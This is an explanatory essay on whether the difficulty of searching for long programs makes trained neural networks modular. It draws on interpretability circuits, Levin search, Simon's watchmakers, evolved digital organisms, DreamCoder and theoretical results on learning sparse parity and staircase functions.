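# Does the cost of searching for large programs push trained networks toward modular internal structure?

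## Programs, circuits and four meanings of "modular"

An artificial neural network is software whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts automatically until the network does its task well. Nobody can tell what the network will do with a new input just by reading its weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out from the weights how a network reaches its answers. How hard this is depends partly on whether trained networks are modular, meaning that they consist of parts with their own jobs that a researcher can study one at a time.

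Some researchers think there is a general reason to expect such parts. A long program is extremely hard to find by trial and error unless the search can find it in pieces that each help on their own. Training produces networks that do complicated things, so these researchers infer that the networks must have formed from pieces, and that the pieces should still be there to find. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require looking inside any particular network. However, words like "program", "piece" and "modular" tend to change meaning from one step of the argument to the next.

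### Weights as a program

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which computes one number, its activation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first works on the raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, each later layer works on the activations of earlier ones, and the last gives the answer. Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, also contain attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. A head's weights determine which earlier words supply information to a given word and what information they supply.

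Before training, the weights are random. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. Gradient descent computes, for every weight *w*, how steeply the loss *L* would change if that weight changed slightly, and nudges the weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small step size. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), draws a random batch of data for each step and repeats the step many times. Each step uses only the slope at the current weights, so it has no information about better solutions further away. Unless the designers add a penalty for something else, the loss depends only on the network's outputs, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss even if their internal structures are very different.

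In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah (2022) compares a trained network to a compiled program. The weights correspond to the binary, the file of machine code that a computer can run but a person can hardly read. The architecture, the fixed arrangement of layers and connections, corresponds to the processor, and neurons correspond to variables in memory. Source code has no counterpart because training produces the weights directly from a goal.

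In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman (2026) uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs, since a single piece with access to every input could just be a table of answers. This sense is stronger than the trivial one, in which any network is a program because it runs on a computer. Furman compares a network to an FPGA, a chip with a generic grid of logic blocks that an engineer configures into a specific circuit. The architecture is the grid and the weights are the configuration. Every configuration takes the same number of bits to write down, but one may use the whole grid while another leaves most of it idle. Furman therefore treats the "effective program" as a level between the weights and the function the network computes. Two networks can give identical answers, one by storing them and the other by calculating them,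 and further training will change the two differently because the loss slopes differently around each.

### The car detector in InceptionV1

A circuit is a part of a trained network that carries out an identifiable computation. It can be made up of neurons, attention heads, weights or directions (fixed combinations of neurons). The standard example comes from InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied its neurons one by one, traced the weights between layers, and found a neuron in a middle-to-late layer that responds to cars. This neuron takes input from detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies in earlier layers. Its weights are arranged so that windows excite it when they appear at the top of the patch of image it covers, and wheels when they appear at the bottom. The car-part detectors take input from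 detectors for simpler shapes, which take input from edge detectors.

Other detectors use the same parts. Curve detectors in an early layer feed later detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, and Furman adds that the edge detectors used to detect wheels also help detect faces and buildings. The evidence for sharing is stronger in early layers than at the level of wheels and windows. *Zoom In* traces how the wheel and window detectors feed the car neuron, but does not trace their connections to detectors for other objects.

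A lookup table would instead store every possible picture with its label. Even for black-and-white pictures of ten by ten pixels, that means 2^100 entries, about 10^30, and the entry for one picture doesn't help label any other. In a monolithic solution, no part does a useful job alone. Deciphering a message encrypted with a good modern cipher is an example, because a key with one wrong digit produces noise. A car detector without its wheel inputs, by contrast, would presumably still detect a fair number of cars by their windows.

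### From search cost to readable networks

Laid out in full, the argument from search cost has four steps:

1. Long programs are very costly to find, because every added instruction multiplies the number of candidates.
2. Training finds complicated solutions at a tolerable cost, so it must find them in pieces that each lower the loss.
3. The trained network therefore consists of small pieces, which it uses over and over.
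4. A person can therefore understand the network piece by piece.

This argument combines steps from different authors. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a 2023 post from a training programme for AI safety researchers, states the first step most directly. Guessing 20 parameters correctly at once is exponentially harder than guessing 10 parameters twice. A network is therefore more likely to learn an algorithm made of two independently useful circuits than an equally good one that it cannot learn one part at a time. The post concludes that networks should show "a preference for modularity and parallelism over depth".

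Furman's January 2026 essay is the fullest recent statement of the wider view. It proposes that deep learning succeeds because it performs a tractable form of program synthesis, a search for simple, compositional algorithms that explain the data. The direct evidence comes from two reverse-engineered networks, InceptionV1 and a small transformer that learned a trigonometric method for modular addition. The essay also gives three pieces of indirect evidence. First, networks can handle inputs with a million dimensions. Approximating arbitrary functions of that many variables would take an impossible number of neurons, so the functions networks learn must have some special structure, which Furman proposes is composition from parts. Second, the same network that generalises well from correctly labelled photographs can also memorise the photographs with random labels, which suggests that it finds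 a short rule when one exists and memorises when none does. Third, networks with different architectures tend to learn similar internal representations.

Furman calls all this a hypothesis and identifies two gaps in it. First, nobody has a satisfactory definition of a program in a space of continuous weights. As the weights change gradually from those of a network with a certain subroutine to those of a network without it, there is no obvious point at which the subroutine disappears. Second, nobody has explained how gradient descent finds good programs when explicit searches for them take exponential time. Furman tentatively suggests that simpler programs may lie on downhill paths to more complex ones, so training can build up to them instead of guessing blindly. This suggestion is step 2 of the chain. The essay offers it as speculation, so it is not independent support for that step.

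The two texts also differ on what training finds. Furman expects something close to the simplest program that fits. According to the 2023 post, training greedily accumulates shallow circuits and heuristics, even where a simpler but less divisible algorithm exists. In its main experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a pattern, either of which was enough to determine the label, and the network learned to use both at comparable rates. The second method was still useful, because if two methods are each certain about 90 per cent of cases and their hard cases are independent, both are uncertain in only 1 per cent. A network that accumulates methods like this does have separate parts, but it could have a very large number of them, many doing overlapping work, which would make it harder to interpret.

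### Four properties under one word

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* examines when networks that are divided into parts also divide the work between those parts. It compares modularity to beauty in art, because everyone agrees that it matters but nobody can define it exactly. Much of the difficulty with the argument from search cost comes from using the word "modular" for four different properties.

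- **Learned in steps:** the network acquires the solution through a sequence of parts, each of which lowers the training loss when it arrives.
- **Small:** the circuit uses only a small fraction of the network and still reproduces the behaviour in question.
- **Reused:** one learned part serves several tasks or inputs, where the alternative is a separate copy for each.
- **Separable:** someone can remove or change one part without damage to the others.

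Imagine a network that receives pictures of two price tags, each between 0 and 99 dollars, and must give the total or identify the higher price, depending on the request. A tidy solution has a digit reader, an adder and a comparer. Suppose the network learns the reader and the adder first and the comparer later, and each part lowers the loss when it appears. The solution has all four properties if each part also uses few neurons, the adder and the comparer share the reader, and an engineer could delete the comparer and still get correct totals.

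Suppose training continues, and the reader and adder drift together until the reader reports every price 3 dollars too high and the adder subtracts 6 from every total. The totals are still right, since (*a* + 3) + (*b* + 3) − 6 = *a* + *b*, and so are the comparisons, since both prices are off by the same amount. The loss is unchanged, so gradient descent has no slope to follow back. But an engineer who swaps in a perfect reader now gets totals that are 6 dollars too low. With enough mutual corrections of this kind, spread over all the neurons, nobody could change one part without disrupting the rest, even though the network learned the parts one after another.

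Other versions of the example show that the other properties don't have to occur together either. If the adder and the comparer each have their own reader, the parts are small and separable but nothing is reused. If a table of all 10,000 pairs of prices replaces the whole circuit, the network can learn it row by row and lose a row without harming the others, but adding uses the entire table and no row helps with any other pair. If the task is instead to flag ten-digit codes whose digits add up to a multiple of ten, the circuit is small but can't be learned in steps when the digits are random, because a version that ignores even one digit does no better than guessing. If the price tags are in cipher, the adder and the comparer can share a decoder that is neither small nor learnable in steps. Parts can also be separable without having been learned. Olah and colleagues set the weights of a family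 of curve detectors by hand, and the result behaved much like the trained originals.

Programmers make a similar distinction. Jackson (2026), in *modularity in software*, lists three benefits of modular code: people can write the modules independently, reuse them, and keep a change to one function in one place. Code loses the first two benefits when one module combines two functions, and the third when one function is spread across two modules.

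The split also appears outside toy models. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained networks to form clusters of neurons that interact little. The circuits became smaller, but the clusters did not become more specialised by task. InceptionV1 has one clean car neuron, but the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mainly respond to dogs. This is an example of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

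So each "therefore" in the chain has to link one property to another. The difficulty of search bears on whether a network learns in steps. Step 3 is about small and reused parts, and reading a network piece by piece requires parts that are also separable, or that at least make sense one at a time. A theoretical result gives some reason to doubt that the difficulty of learning leads to separable parts. Agarwala, Das and colleagues (2021), in *One Network Fits All?*, proved that SGD can teach one undivided two-layer network many unrelated tasks. When the tasks are simple linear classifications and their inputs fall into well-separated clusters, the data required is just the sum of what each task needs alone. They conclude that the time and data needed for learning cannot by themselves explain the modularity of brains, if brains learn by anything like SGD. The proof relies on very wide networks,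 whose individual weights hardly move in training, so it provides little evidence about the parts that form in a practical network. It does rule out a general law that a network needs separate machinery to learn unrelated tasks.

### Structure at the wrong level

Most trained networks do not appear to consist of parts. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes how each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to have several functions. Furman replies, using an example from neuroscience, that failure to find structure with present tools is weak evidence that none exists.

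In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers with 3,510 transistors, as if it were a brain. The "behaviours" were three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that these transistors are specific to that game, because they belong to simple devices such as adders, which are not specific to any game. The experiment did not recover the chip's clear hierarchy of registers, adders and logic gates.

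Furman thinks neural networks may be like the chip, with a real program that isn't organised neuron by neuron. The chip example shows that this can happen, but not that it is likely for any given network, because researchers could check the chip against a diagram and have none for a network. The example is also hard to reconcile with step 4. On Furman's account, the vision circuits and the modular-addition network are unusually easy to read because special constraints, such as the sparse connections of image networks, pushed their programs into a readable form. If so, most other networks could be just as structured inside and still be very hard to read.

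## Why long programs are expensive to find

Suppose a program consists of *n* yes/no choices, exactly one combination works, and the only way to test a combination is to run the finished program. There are 2^*n* combinations, so random guessing takes 2^*n* trials on average, and each extra choice doubles that number. Keeping a list of failed guesses to avoid repeating them would only cut the average roughly in half.

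Now suppose the program splits into *k* equal pieces and the searcher can check each piece alone. One piece takes about 2^(*n*/*k*) trials, so the total is about

*k* · 2^(*n*/*k*)

Trying every program made of 20 binary choices takes 1,048,576 trials. If the two halves of the program can be searched separately, each takes 1,024 trials, for a total of 2,048, which is 512 times fewer. For 100 choices, searching for the whole program takes about 10^30 trials, while searching for ten equal pieces separately takes 10,240.

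The search takes the fewest trials when the pieces are equal in size. If the 20 choices split into 15 and 5, it takes 32,768 + 32 trials, nearly all of them for the larger piece. A searcher with a million trials can therefore expect to find very long programs if no piece has more than about 20 choices.

The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If a thousand work, the search takes about a thousandth as many tries, as if the program were ten choices shorter. Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same outputs, so a network with a billion weights is not equivalent to a program with a billion choices, and we cannot determine *n* from the network's size.

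### Levin search

A search must also deal with candidate programs that run for a very long time or never stop. The computer scientist Leonid Levin recalls noticing that ideas Andrei Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff had used to define complexity also gave a nearly optimal method for any search problem. The method, now called Levin search, runs all programs side by side. As the blog post *Searching for Bobby Fisher* explains, a program of length *ℓ* bits gets a share of the computing time proportional to 2^(−*ℓ*), so each extra bit halves its share.

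A program that needs *T* steps and gets a share of 2^(−*ℓ*) finishes after about 2^*ℓ* · *T* steps in total. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, write the bound as

*T*_U(*x*) ≤ 2^*ℓ*(*A*) · *T*_A(*x*)

Here *x* is the problem, *A* is any program that solves it, *T*_A is the time *A* takes (including the time to check the answer), and *T*_U is the time the whole search takes. The search finds a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps within about a billion steps. The multiplier, about a million in this example, doesn't depend on how hard the particular problem is, so theorists call the method optimal up to a constant factor, but that constant can be enormous.

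The bound is an upper limit on the computation one search method needs, so it does not prove that every method needs that much. That conclusion requires the counting argument's assumption that a test shows only whether a finished program works. More information can make guessing unnecessary. For example, someone who knows the sum and difference of two numbers can find both by algebra.

### Two conditions

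Searching for a program piece by piece takes little compute only if each piece improves the score by itself and remains intact during the search for the next one.

If a correct first half of the 20-choice program earns no credit until the second half is also correct, all 1,024 versions of the first half get the same score. The searcher can't tell which one to keep and has to try each of them with all 1,024 versions of the second half. That takes 1,048,576 trials, as many as guessing the whole program at once. The finished program may still have two distinct halves, but they don't make it easier to find. In sparse parity, the task is to tell whether an odd number of a few secretly chosen input bits are 1. It is a standard test of learning because it gives no credit for part of the answer.

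Suppose instead that the first half does earn credit, but each failed attempt at the second half scrambles the first with probability *q*, and the searcher then has to find it again. The average number of trials is

2 · 2^10 + *q* · 2^10 · (2^10 − 1)

Without scrambling, the search takes 2,048 trials on average. If each failed trial has a 1 per cent chance of scrambling the first half, the average rises to about 12,500, and a 10 per cent chance raises it to about 107,000. If every failed trial scrambles the first half, the search takes 1,049,600 trials, slightly more than guessing both halves at once. A network has this problem when it loses an old skill while training on new data.

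### Watchmakers and a clicking safe

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) contains the best-known early version of the argument, which mainly concerns the second condition. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts. Whenever the phone rings, the assembly they are working on falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch.

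Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 each time a part is added. Tempus then finishes only 44 of every million watches he starts, while Hora finishes nine in ten of the assemblies he starts. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 + 10 + 1), but he loses only about 5 parts of work at each interruption, compared with about 100 for Tempus. Simon estimates from these figures that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. He assumes that Hora adds five parts in every attempt, although a successful attempt takes ten, and correcting this lowers the ratio to about 2,000.

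In Simon's second example, a burglar searches for the combination to a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Trying combinations blindly takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. Both conditions hold here, because the burglar gets feedback on each dial separately and never has to touch a correct dial again.

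Simon then proposed that nature is full of hierarchies, systems made of parts that are themselves made of parts, because these are the complex forms that have had time to evolve. In the argument about neural networks, the success of the search is likewise the evidence that the finished network has parts. However, the parable explains why stable parts are useful but assumes that they are available, because Hora designed his subassemblies to hold together.

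Simon did not derive separability from the watchmakers either. He called it near-decomposability, meaning that interactions within subsystems are much stronger than those between them. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated rooms, where temperatures even out within each room in hours but across the building only in days. His evidence that such systems are common came from economics, organisations and chemistry, though he thought they make up a tiny share of all conceivable systems.

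### Evolving a logic function

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested the first condition with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. The ancestor had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. Organisms could earn extra processing time by performing logic functions on 32-bit strings. The function with the largest reward, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. It requires at least five uses of the only logic instruction available, coordinated with many other instructions.

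When the experimenters rewarded eight simpler functions as well as EQU, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. None of 50 did when only EQU was rewarded, although these populations tried more programs (about 21.5 million each on average, against 12.2 million). No particular simpler function was necessary. Of another 360 populations, 124 still evolved EQU when the experimenters withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions.

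The second condition held only loosely. In the lineage traced mutation by mutation, one mutation disabled a simple function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU, and reversing the harmful one made EQU disappear. In 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that completed EQU destroyed at least one simpler function. A population can survive such losses because thousands of other organisms keep the old functions. Gradient descent usually trains one network, so there are no others to preserve a function it loses.

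Lenski and colleagues also analyzed the first program in this lineage that could perform EQU. A single mutation had completed the function, but blanking out any one of 35 of the program's 60 instructions destroyed it. Simpler functions also depended on 22 of those 35. So evolution found EQU in small steps and reused earlier machinery, but most of the instructions EQU needed could not be removed without also damaging a simpler function.

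### Libraries of subroutines

Levin search treats every problem as new. Achille and Soatto recount Solomonoff's observation that experience with earlier problems lets a solver describe new solutions more briefly, for example by reusing components. If the solver can call a stored routine with 4 bits instead of writing it out in 12, the search is 2^8, or 256, times faster. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) extended Levin search to a series of problems in which new programs can adapt and reuse earlier ones.

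*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that writes programs to fit a handful of examples. It searches for solutions to a set of tasks, looks for fragments that recur in those solutions, and adds them to a library as new functions. It also trains a neural network to guess which functions a new task will need. The difficulty of the search is roughly *breadth*^*depth*, where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of plausible functions at each point. A library makes programs shorter but adds more functions to choose from, which usually makes the search easier overall. The saving can be large. Ten functions and 32 calls give 10^32 possible sequences, while thirty functions and five calls give about 24 million.

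In the list-processing tasks, the system first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest element, and then used that to find the *n*th largest. With this last function, it could sort a list in five calls, and it found this solution in under ten minutes. The same program takes 32 calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it. On 108 text-editing problems, the system solved 3.7 per cent within ten minutes before learning and 79.6 per cent after.

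DreamCoder is designed to encourage reuse. It adds a function to its library only if that reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions, which favors functions that many solutions can use. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) contrasts this with newer systems that simply prompt a language model to write reusable functions. One such system, LEGO-Prover, stores lemmas (small intermediate theorems) for use in later proofs. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) found no evidence that it ever reused one directly, apparently because the lemmas were too specific to the problems they came from. Storing pieces is evidently not enough to get them reused, and ordinary neural network training has no separate phase for finding and merging repeated fragments.

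### The low-hanging fruit prior

A prior here is a tendency to favour some programs over others that fit the data equally well. The best-known prior favours short programs, giving each program a weight of about 2^(−length). *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* proposes that gradient descent has a different prior, because adding to an existing solution is usually easier than replacing it, even with a simpler one.

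In the post's example, one solution consists of two useful circuits, each with 10 parameters to get right, and the other is indivisible but has only 15. If each parameter is a yes/no choice, a preference for short programs gives the shorter solution 32 times the weight. But finding it takes 32,768 trials, compared with 2,048 for the two circuits, so a search that works piece by piece will probably find the longer solution first. This is the post's argument for expecting many shallow circuits working in parallel.

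A speed prior depends on a program's running time as well as its length. One version, based on Levin search, ranks programs by 2^length × running time. The table compares three invented programs that give the same answers.

| Program | Choices | Run time (steps) | 2^length × run time | Trials, searching in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 15, indivisible | 10,000 | 328 million | 32,768 |
| Fast | 18, indivisible | 100 | 26 million | 262,144 |
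| Divisible | 20, in two halves | 1,000 | 1,049 million | 2,048 |

A preference for brevity selects Short, this speed prior selects Fast, and the low-hanging fruit prior selects Divisible. Other speed priors penalise depth, the number of operations that must run in sequence. These are closer to the low-hanging fruit prior because both favour parallel circuits, but they still differ over deep programs. Once a network has several useful shallow circuits, a new circuit can improve on their outputs, and another can build on that. Training could reach a very deep program this way, as long as every addition lowers the loss.

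In the post's experiment with digits and patterns, where the network learned to use both cues, the experimenters also shifted the trained weights in directions chosen to disable one circuit and keep the other. The kept circuit's loss hardly changed, while the disabled circuit's loss rose sharply. The whole network's loss also rose, but stayed about ten times lower than the disabled circuit's. The learned parts were separable here, but the experimenters had built two separate cues into the data. The directions that separated the circuits looked much like random combinations of weights, so inspecting neurons one at a time would not have revealed the division.

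The partial loss of accuracy matters for the theory because it shows that the two circuits were not fully redundant. If they had been, a network that had learned one would have gained nothing from learning the other, and training would have stopped there. Each circuit handled some images that the other handled poorly, so the training loss still sloped downwards towards having both. The researchers had expected to find a direction in which they could remove one circuit without increasing that loss, but they did not find one.

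This experiment supports the claim that training can accumulate several methods for the same task, but it is weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once, so it could learn two cues at similar rates rather than one after the other. The experiment also included no shorter, indivisible program that the network could have learned instead. The predictions of the low-hanging fruit prior and a preference for brevity differ most clearly when such a program is available.

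A second experiment went partly against the theory. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* also follows the training of a small network on modular addition, which it solves with several overlapping circuits. A purely greedy search should find these circuits one by one, at independent times. The circuits did form in sequence, but often two or three appeared at the same time or nearly so. The researchers had no firm explanation and had not analysed the timing statistically. They suspected that the timing depends on the detailed shape of the loss around the solution, which also affects how hard a single circuit is to learn, however many parameters it has.

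### From cheap search to learning in steps

If the counting argument applies to training, it supports one of the four properties, learning in steps. To find a long program with a feasible amount of search, training must build it in increments that are each small enough to find and that each improve performance. However, gradient descent has more information than the burglar with the clicking safe, because it gets a slope for every weight at every update. When it fits a straight line to data, for example, it can improve the line's height and tilt together from the start, rather than finding one first. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a network learns a given task in distinct steps.

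One small change can complete a mechanism that depends on half the program, as it did with EQU, so small increments do not imply small circuits either.

Reuse saves more trials when a task doesn't reward the shared piece on its own. Suppose two tasks need the same piece, made of ten binary choices, and each rewards it directly. Finding it once takes 1,024 trials and finding it twice takes 2,048, so reuse saves only 1,024. Now suppose the second task needs that piece plus ten new choices, and rewards nothing until all twenty are right. A search that can reuse the piece needs about 1,024 trials, and one that can't needs 1,048,576. DreamCoder can reuse a stored function by calling it by name. In a neural network, the old circuit's output has to reach the place where the new task needs it, in a form the new circuit can use.

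The search argument requires each piece to keep lowering the loss while training searches for the next one, but the later piece can still depend on the earlier one in ways that prevent either from being changed alone. Separability therefore requires something else that penalizes this dependence. Researchers did this in some experiments with evolved circuits by repeatedly changing the goal, which gave an advantage to circuits whose parts were easy to rearrange.

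## What gradient descent can learn only in steps

Gradient descent might avoid the exponential time that blind search takes, because the gradient shows which way to adjust each weight. Researchers usually test this with parity, a task for which they can calculate how much information the gradient provides.

### Parity and sparse parity

In the general problem, someone secretly picks *k* of the *n* input bits, and the learner receives random *n*-bit strings, each labelled with the parity of its secret bits (1 if an odd number of them are 1, 0 otherwise). The problem is sparse when *k* is much smaller than *n*. With 3 secret bits among 50, there are 50 · 49 · 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible sets of secret bits.

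A very small network can compute the answer. If *s* is the number of secret bits that equal 1, then

parity = *s* − 2 · max(0, *s* − 1) + 2 · max(0, *s* − 2)

This gives 0, 1, 0, 1 for *s* = 0, 1, 2, 3. Three neurons are enough, each with a weight of 1 on the secret bits and 0 on the other 47.

Linear algebra can find the secret subset quickly. Each labelled string gives an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, with 50 unknowns that record whether each bit is in the subset. About 60 random strings determine the subset 99.9 per cent of the time, and Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations, then finds it in roughly *n*³ operations, whether there are 3 secret bits or 25. But the method needs correct labels. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) notes that theorists believe even a tiny share of wrong labels makes the running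 time of every algorithm grow as *n* to a power proportional to *k*, and cryptographers have built schemes on that belief.

### Why a partly right guess earns nothing

If we write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, the parity label *y* is the product of the secret bits. The parities of two different subsets are uncorrelated. Some bit belongs to only one of the subsets, and since that bit is +1 as often as −1, the two parities agree on exactly half of all strings. If the secret bits are 3, 17 and 41, a learner who guesses 3, 17 and 20 matches half the labels, and so does a learner who gets all three wrong.

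The same fact limits the slopes. With squared error, a weight's average slope depends on the secret only through the average of *y* · *g*(*x*), where *g*(*x*) is how fast the network's output changes with that weight. Suppose *g* has a mean square of 1. Because the parities are uncorrelated with one another, *g*'s squared correlations with all of them add up to at most 1, so with *M* candidate subsets the average squared correlation is at most 1/*M*.

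For 3 secret bits among 50, that makes the typical correlation at most 1/140. An average over *m* random examples has sampling noise of about 1/√*m*, so the noise is as small as the signal only after about 19,600 examples, one per candidate. For 25 secret bits among 50, it takes about 10^14 examples.

Theorists state the general result in terms of statistical queries. In this model, the learner can request the average of any function of the inputs and label, and receives it with some error, but never sees an individual example. Gradient descent on large, noisy batches fits the model because each slope is an approximate average. Finding *k* secret bits among *n* then takes on the order of *n*^*k* queries, even though a small number of examples contains enough information to identify them. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets, so after 20 examples the chance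 that any of the 19,599 wrong subsets remains is below 2 per cent.

### Ordinary networks near the limit

Barak and colleagues tested how close standard training comes to this bound. They trained 15 network designs on 2, 3 or 4 secret bits among 10, 20 or 30, with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination of these settings, networks trained with at least one of four learning rates reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 updates in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of updates grew roughly as *n* to a power proportional to *k*, though the growth became steeper on larger problems.

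In most designs the loss barely moved for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The evidence suggests that the drop was not a lucky find in a blind search. Blind search would succeed most often on its earliest tries, but a million short runs produced no early successes. The timing of the drop also depended mainly on the starting weights, and hardly on which random examples the network saw.

A small difference between slopes explains this. If a neuron starts with equal weights on all inputs, it is active when at least half of them are +1, and the slope for its weight on bit *i* depends on the average of *y* · *x*ᵢ while it is active. If bit *i* is secret, *x*ᵢ cancels its own factor in *y* and leaves a product of *k* − 1 bits. Otherwise, *y* · *x*ᵢ is a product of *k* + 1 bits. A majority vote correlates more strongly with the shorter product, so the secret bits get slightly steeper slopes.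 For 4 secret bits among 51, the difference is on the order of 1/360 and becomes detectable after roughly 130,000 examples. Training then amplifies the weights on the secret bits long before the loss improves.

Gradient descent thus needs about as much computation as trying all the subsets, although it works quite differently. These results weaken step 2 of the argument from search cost, at least as stated, because the networks learned small monolithic solutions in which no part lowered the loss by itself. Training needs such separately useful parts only when it would otherwise go too long without lowering the loss. The parts don't have to be layers, either. Barak and colleagues trained a deep network to near-perfect accuracy on a parity task where training one layer at a time could not beat chance.

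### Staircases and leaps

Now suppose the target for 3 secret bits *a*, *b* and *c* among 50 also rewards the first bit and the first pair:

*x*ₐ + *x*ₐ*x*_b + *x*ₐ*x*_b*x*_c

Only one bit, *x*ₐ, is correlated with this target, and the learner can find it by checking all 50 bits. It can then check the 49 pairs that contain *x*ₐ, and then the 48 triples that contain the correct pair. The added terms make the target more complicated to write down, but they reduce the search from 19,600 checks to 147.

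A function like this is a staircase. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, define it roughly as a function that, for every product of two or more bits it contains, also contains a product with exactly one of those bits missing. They trained the same five-layer network on two targets with 30 inputs. It learned a ten-step staircase almost perfectly, picking up the products in order of length, but did no better than chance on the ten-bit parity alone. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten bits from 30, but finding them one at a time takes 255 checks.

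Many targets have uneven steps. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure the worst step by its leap. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any product introduces, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. They conjecture that a standard network with *d* inputs needs about *d*^(leap − 1) updates, or about *d* if the leap is 1. The table applies this to 100 inputs, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

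| Target | Leap | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ | 1 | 100 |
| *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ | 4 | 1 million |
| *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆ | 6 | 10 billion |
| *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆ | 3 | 10,000 |

A single intermediate reward halfway to the six-bit product reduces the training needed to learn it by a factor of a million. The total training needed depends almost entirely on the largest leap, just as the search time for a program of binary choices depended on its largest piece.

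In one simulation by Abbe and colleagues, the target had products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each containing the one before. The network learned them in that order, with a long plateau before each drop in the loss. Abbe and colleagues proved the conjecture only for a two-layer network trained with a modified procedure on a class of functions with bell-curve inputs, and their proof of stepwise learning requires the leaps to grow as training proceeds. The theory also assumes fresh examples at every update, and they expect that reusing examples would reduce the data needed.

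### Easy examples alongside hard ones

In a staircase the help is written into the target. Training data can supply it too, by including easier versions of the task.

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied chains of lookups. In their informal example, a model is given a text stating that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and is asked when John plays. Answering requires knowing that quarterbacks play football, which isn't in the text. In the formal task, the model starts from one of *N* items and alternates between *k* lookup tables in the prompt and *k* hidden ones that it has to learn.

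A transformer needs only about log₂ *k* layers for this, because each layer can join two chains of equal length into one twice as long. But with only full-length examples, any statistical-query learner needs either a number of queries or a precision that grows exponentially with *k*, even though about *kN* log *N* examples contain enough information. When the training data also include chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on, gradient descent succeeds with a number of examples that grows only polynomially. This works whether the shorter chains come first or are mixed in from the start. When they are mixed in, a layer gets almost no useful gradient until the layer below it has learned its part, so the network still learns the lengths in order.

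The proof uses a simplified transformer with some of its weights fixed. Wang and colleagues also trained a standard transformer on 100,000 examples. It learned chains of length 4 when the data mixed lengths 1, 2 and 4, but failed when every example had length 4.

Another way to supply the steps is to score the intermediate results. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2025) splits parity into a tree of two-bit parities, so that 8 secret bits are combined into four pairs, then two groups of four, then the answer. The paper proves that a one-layer transformer can learn the whole tree in a single gradient update if training scores every intermediate result and supplies the correct earlier ones. In an experiment with 32 secret bits among 64, a model scored only on its final answer made no progress, while a model trained with scored steps and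 correct earlier results solved the task. The final answer improved only after the lower levels were in place, so a loss based on the final answer alone would not have rewarded learning those levels.

*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) builds parity up differently, adding one bit per phase to a parity that the model can already compute.

A model can sometimes learn to reason in steps without being scored on each one. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning in which a model tries chains of reasoning and gets a reward only for a correct final answer. If partly correct chains are more likely than wrong chains to reach the right answer, the number of training rounds grows at most with the square of the chain's length. Without that advantage, training may take exponentially long.

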